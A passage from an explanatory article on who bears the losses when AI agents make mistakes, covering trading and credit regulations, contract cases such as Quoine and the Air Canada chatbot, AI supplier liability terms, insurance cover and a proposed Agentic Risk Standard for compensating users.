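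| Binding rule | Who must comply | Main requirement | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Rule 15c3-5 | Brokers with direct access to exchanges | Automatic limits before each order | 2011 |
| EU Delegated Regulation 2017/589 | Investment firms that trade by algorithm | Testing, preset limits and a way to cancel all orders | January 2018 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Organisations making solely automated decisions with significant effects | Human intervention and a chance to contest | May 2018 |
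| Consumer Credit Directive | Lenders assessing consumers by automated means | Explanation and human review on request | 20 November 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Suppliers and users of systems that assess people's creditworthiness | Testing, records and human oversight | 2 December 2027 |

### Who chooses the number

None of the rules in the table sets a maximum error rate or a minimum profit for an unsupervised agent. Brokers under Rule 15c3-5 choose their own credit limits. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy but gives no figure. The FSB's draft also leaves thresholds to firms, although it suggests that riskier uses may justify higher standards.

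The precise numbers in the EU trading rules concern the equipment. For example, monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem, and firms must test their systems with twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. An agent could meet both requirements even if its trades lose money.

Regulators have a good reason to let firms set the acceptable error rate. A 1% error rate may be excellent for $20 refunds that a shop can absorb but terrible for $2 million payments that nobody can reverse. A regulator that chose one figure for both would make the refunds too expensive to automate or the payments too dangerous. It would also have to revise the figure often as models improved.

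A firm that bears only part of the loss may set its standard too low. Suppose a wrongful refusal costs a lender $300 in lost interest and the applicant $5,000. A lender that counts only its own loss will spend no more than $300 to prevent a refusal that does $5,300 of harm. Regulators could reduce this problem without setting a universal error rate by requiring the lender to record its threshold before the trial and explain how it counted the applicant's losses.

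### Firms, customers and counterparties

A firm usually can't get out of a bad deal by blaming its agent. Under a uniform law that almost every US state has adopted, software agents can form a contract between two firms even if no person reviewed it. If the kettle shop's agent orders 400 kettles instead of 40, the shop will probably have to pay for them, unless the supplier agrees to cancel or should have realised the order was a mistake.

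A Singapore case shows how hard that second exception can be to use. In 2017, a fault at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine caused its software to buy ether, a digital currency, from the trader B2C2 on behalf of some customers. The customers paid in bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate, a price B2C2's software had set automatically. Quoine reversed the trades, but Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that it had no right to. To decide whether B2C2 had knowingly exploited a mistake, the court looked at what B2C2's programmer knew and intended when he wrote the software, and found that he did not know of any such mistake.

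This test will be harder to apply to an AI agent built on a language model, because no programmer chose the price in advance. A court might look instead at the agent's instructions, or at whether the firm saw the price and said nothing. Until courts settle the question, a firm should assume that its agent's agreements bind it, and should set authority limits that stop the agent from accepting absurd prices.

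An AI agent's promises to customers can also bind a firm. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 after the airline's chatbot gave him wrong information about a discount for bereaved travellers. The tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website, rejecting its argument that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot told him. At that rate, an agent that gives the same wrong answer to 1,000 customers could cost a firm C$800,000.

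Customers still bear losses they don't notice or can't prove. A passenger has to know the chatbot was wrong before he can complain, and few people would go to a tribunal over a $25 refund. The FSB's draft suggests that firms tell customers when AI might materially influence a decision about them, and offer a way to have a person review the decision. These steps would help customers recover their losses, but a firm that finds a fault should also look for the affected customers itself.

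Who bears the loss is less clear when the agent belongs to the customer. US law limits a consumer's loss from an unauthorised electronic payment, often to $50 if she quickly reports a stolen card. But if she lends her card to a friend, the friend's payments generally count as authorised until she tells the bank to stop them. If the law treats an agent like that friend, a consumer whose agent buys the wrong flight may have no claim against her bank. She would have to rely on the airline's refund policy or the agent supplier's terms.

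### The AI supplier

AI suppliers' standard contracts usually leave most of the risk with the user. A common term limits the supplier's liability to the fees the user paid in the previous year. The kettle shop pays $1 an order in model fees and places 1,000 orders a year. If the agent sends $10,000 to a fake supplier, the shop could recover at most $1,000 under such a term, and only if it could show that the AI supplier was at fault.

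The FSB's draft suggests that financial firms seek warranties (promises to meet a standard) and indemnities (promises to cover a loss) when a supplier won't explain enough about its system. GFMA replied that firms may lack the bargaining power to get them, because many firms depend on a few AI suppliers. A small firm such as a shop has almost no chance of getting them if the largest banks find it difficult. For a small firm, the more useful option in the draft is to limit the system to low-risk tasks or not use it at all.

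Suppliers also know much more than their customers about how a model was trained and what has changed. GFMA therefore wants suppliers to tell firms promptly about material changes to their models. Prompt notice would help even without compensation for losses, because a firm that knows about a change can reduce the agent's authority before the first loss.

UK regulators can directly supervise technology suppliers that the Treasury designates as critical. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the scheme is in operation, but the Treasury hasn't designated any suppliers yet. Such supervision could prevent some failures, but it wouldn't compensate a firm for its losses.

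The EU's new Product Liability Directive won't help much with trading or payment losses either. It covers products, including software, that go on the market after 9 December 2026, but it compensates individuals for harm such as injury or damaged property, not for purely financial losses.

### Insurance

Some insurers now sell cover for AI that performs badly. Munich Re has done so since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, which arranges cover through insurers at Lloyd's of London, launched a policy that pays when an AI system performs worse than it did when the insurer assessed it. Armilla's chief executive gave the example of a chatbot whose accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. The insured firm would still bear any losses from the original 5% of errors. *Summary of document history* (FSB, 2026) lists the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which insures AI agents, among those who commented on the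 FSB's draft.

Ordinary business policies may not cover an agent's mistakes. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard wording for US insurers, has offered clauses that exclude claims involving generative AI from general liability policies. Crime policies often cover losses when a fraudster tricks an employee into making a payment, but an AI agent isn't an employee, so an insurer might dispute a claim if the agent was tricked. Some losses can't be insured at all. The FCA, for example, bans firms from insuring against its fines. A firm should ask its insurer in writing whether its policies cover payments that no person approved.

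An insurance policy's deductible and maximum payment can make it worth much less than it seems. Suppose the kettle shop buys cover with a deductible of $1,000, which is the part of each loss that the shop pays itself, and a maximum payment of $5,000. If the agent loses $10,000 to a fake supplier, the insurer pays $5,000 and the shop bears the other $5,000. If the shop already limits each order to $900, which costs nothing, no single loss reaches the deductible, so the policy would never pay.

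Insurers face the same lack of evidence as the firms they insure. Suppose an insurer covers losses of $5,000 each, and the agent has placed 600 orders without paying a fake supplier. By the rule of three, the insurer can rule out only failure rates above 1 in 200. If it prices the policy for that rate, it must charge $25 an order, which is more than the $24 the shop gains per order by using the agent instead of its present process. If the true rate is 1 in 2,000, a fair price would be only $2.50. An insurer that covers many firms could collect enough data to lower the price, as long as the firms use similar agents.

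But similar agents may fail at the same time. A house fire in Leeds doesn't make a fire in Lisbon more likely, so an insurer can use most customers' premiums to pay for a few customers' losses. If 5,000 shops use the same model and an update makes it accept a new kind of fake invoice, they may all claim in the same week. The insurer would need to cap its total payments, so some shops could receive less than they expected.

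### A guaranteed limit on users' losses

In 2026, T54, which develops payment systems for AI agents, and its co-authors proposed the Agentic Risk Standard, which would build compensation into each transaction. When a user only pays the agent's provider a fee, a third party would hold the fee until the agent has done the work. When the agent needs the user's money in advance, for example to trade, an underwriter would assess the risk, charge a premium and promise to compensate the user if the agent fails in a way the contract covers. The underwriter could also require the provider to put up its own money.

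Suppose a user gives an agent $1,000 to exchange into euros, and the provider has deposited $300. If the agent sends the money to the wrong account, the user gets back $300 from the provider's deposit and $700 from the underwriter. The user loses only the premium and any costs the contract doesn't cover. The provider has a financial reason to prevent mistakes, which it wouldn't have if its terms excluded all liability.

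The proposal works best when everyone can agree on whether the agent failed. A payment to the wrong account is easy to check. If a trading agent loses 20% in a falling market, the user and the provider may disagree about whether the agent failed or was unlucky. The contract would need to set a standard in advance, such as a ban on trades above a certain size, because otherwise the underwriter would be covering market losses as well as the agent's errors. It would also have to exclude users who deliberately give vague instructions and claim compensation when the result disappoints them.
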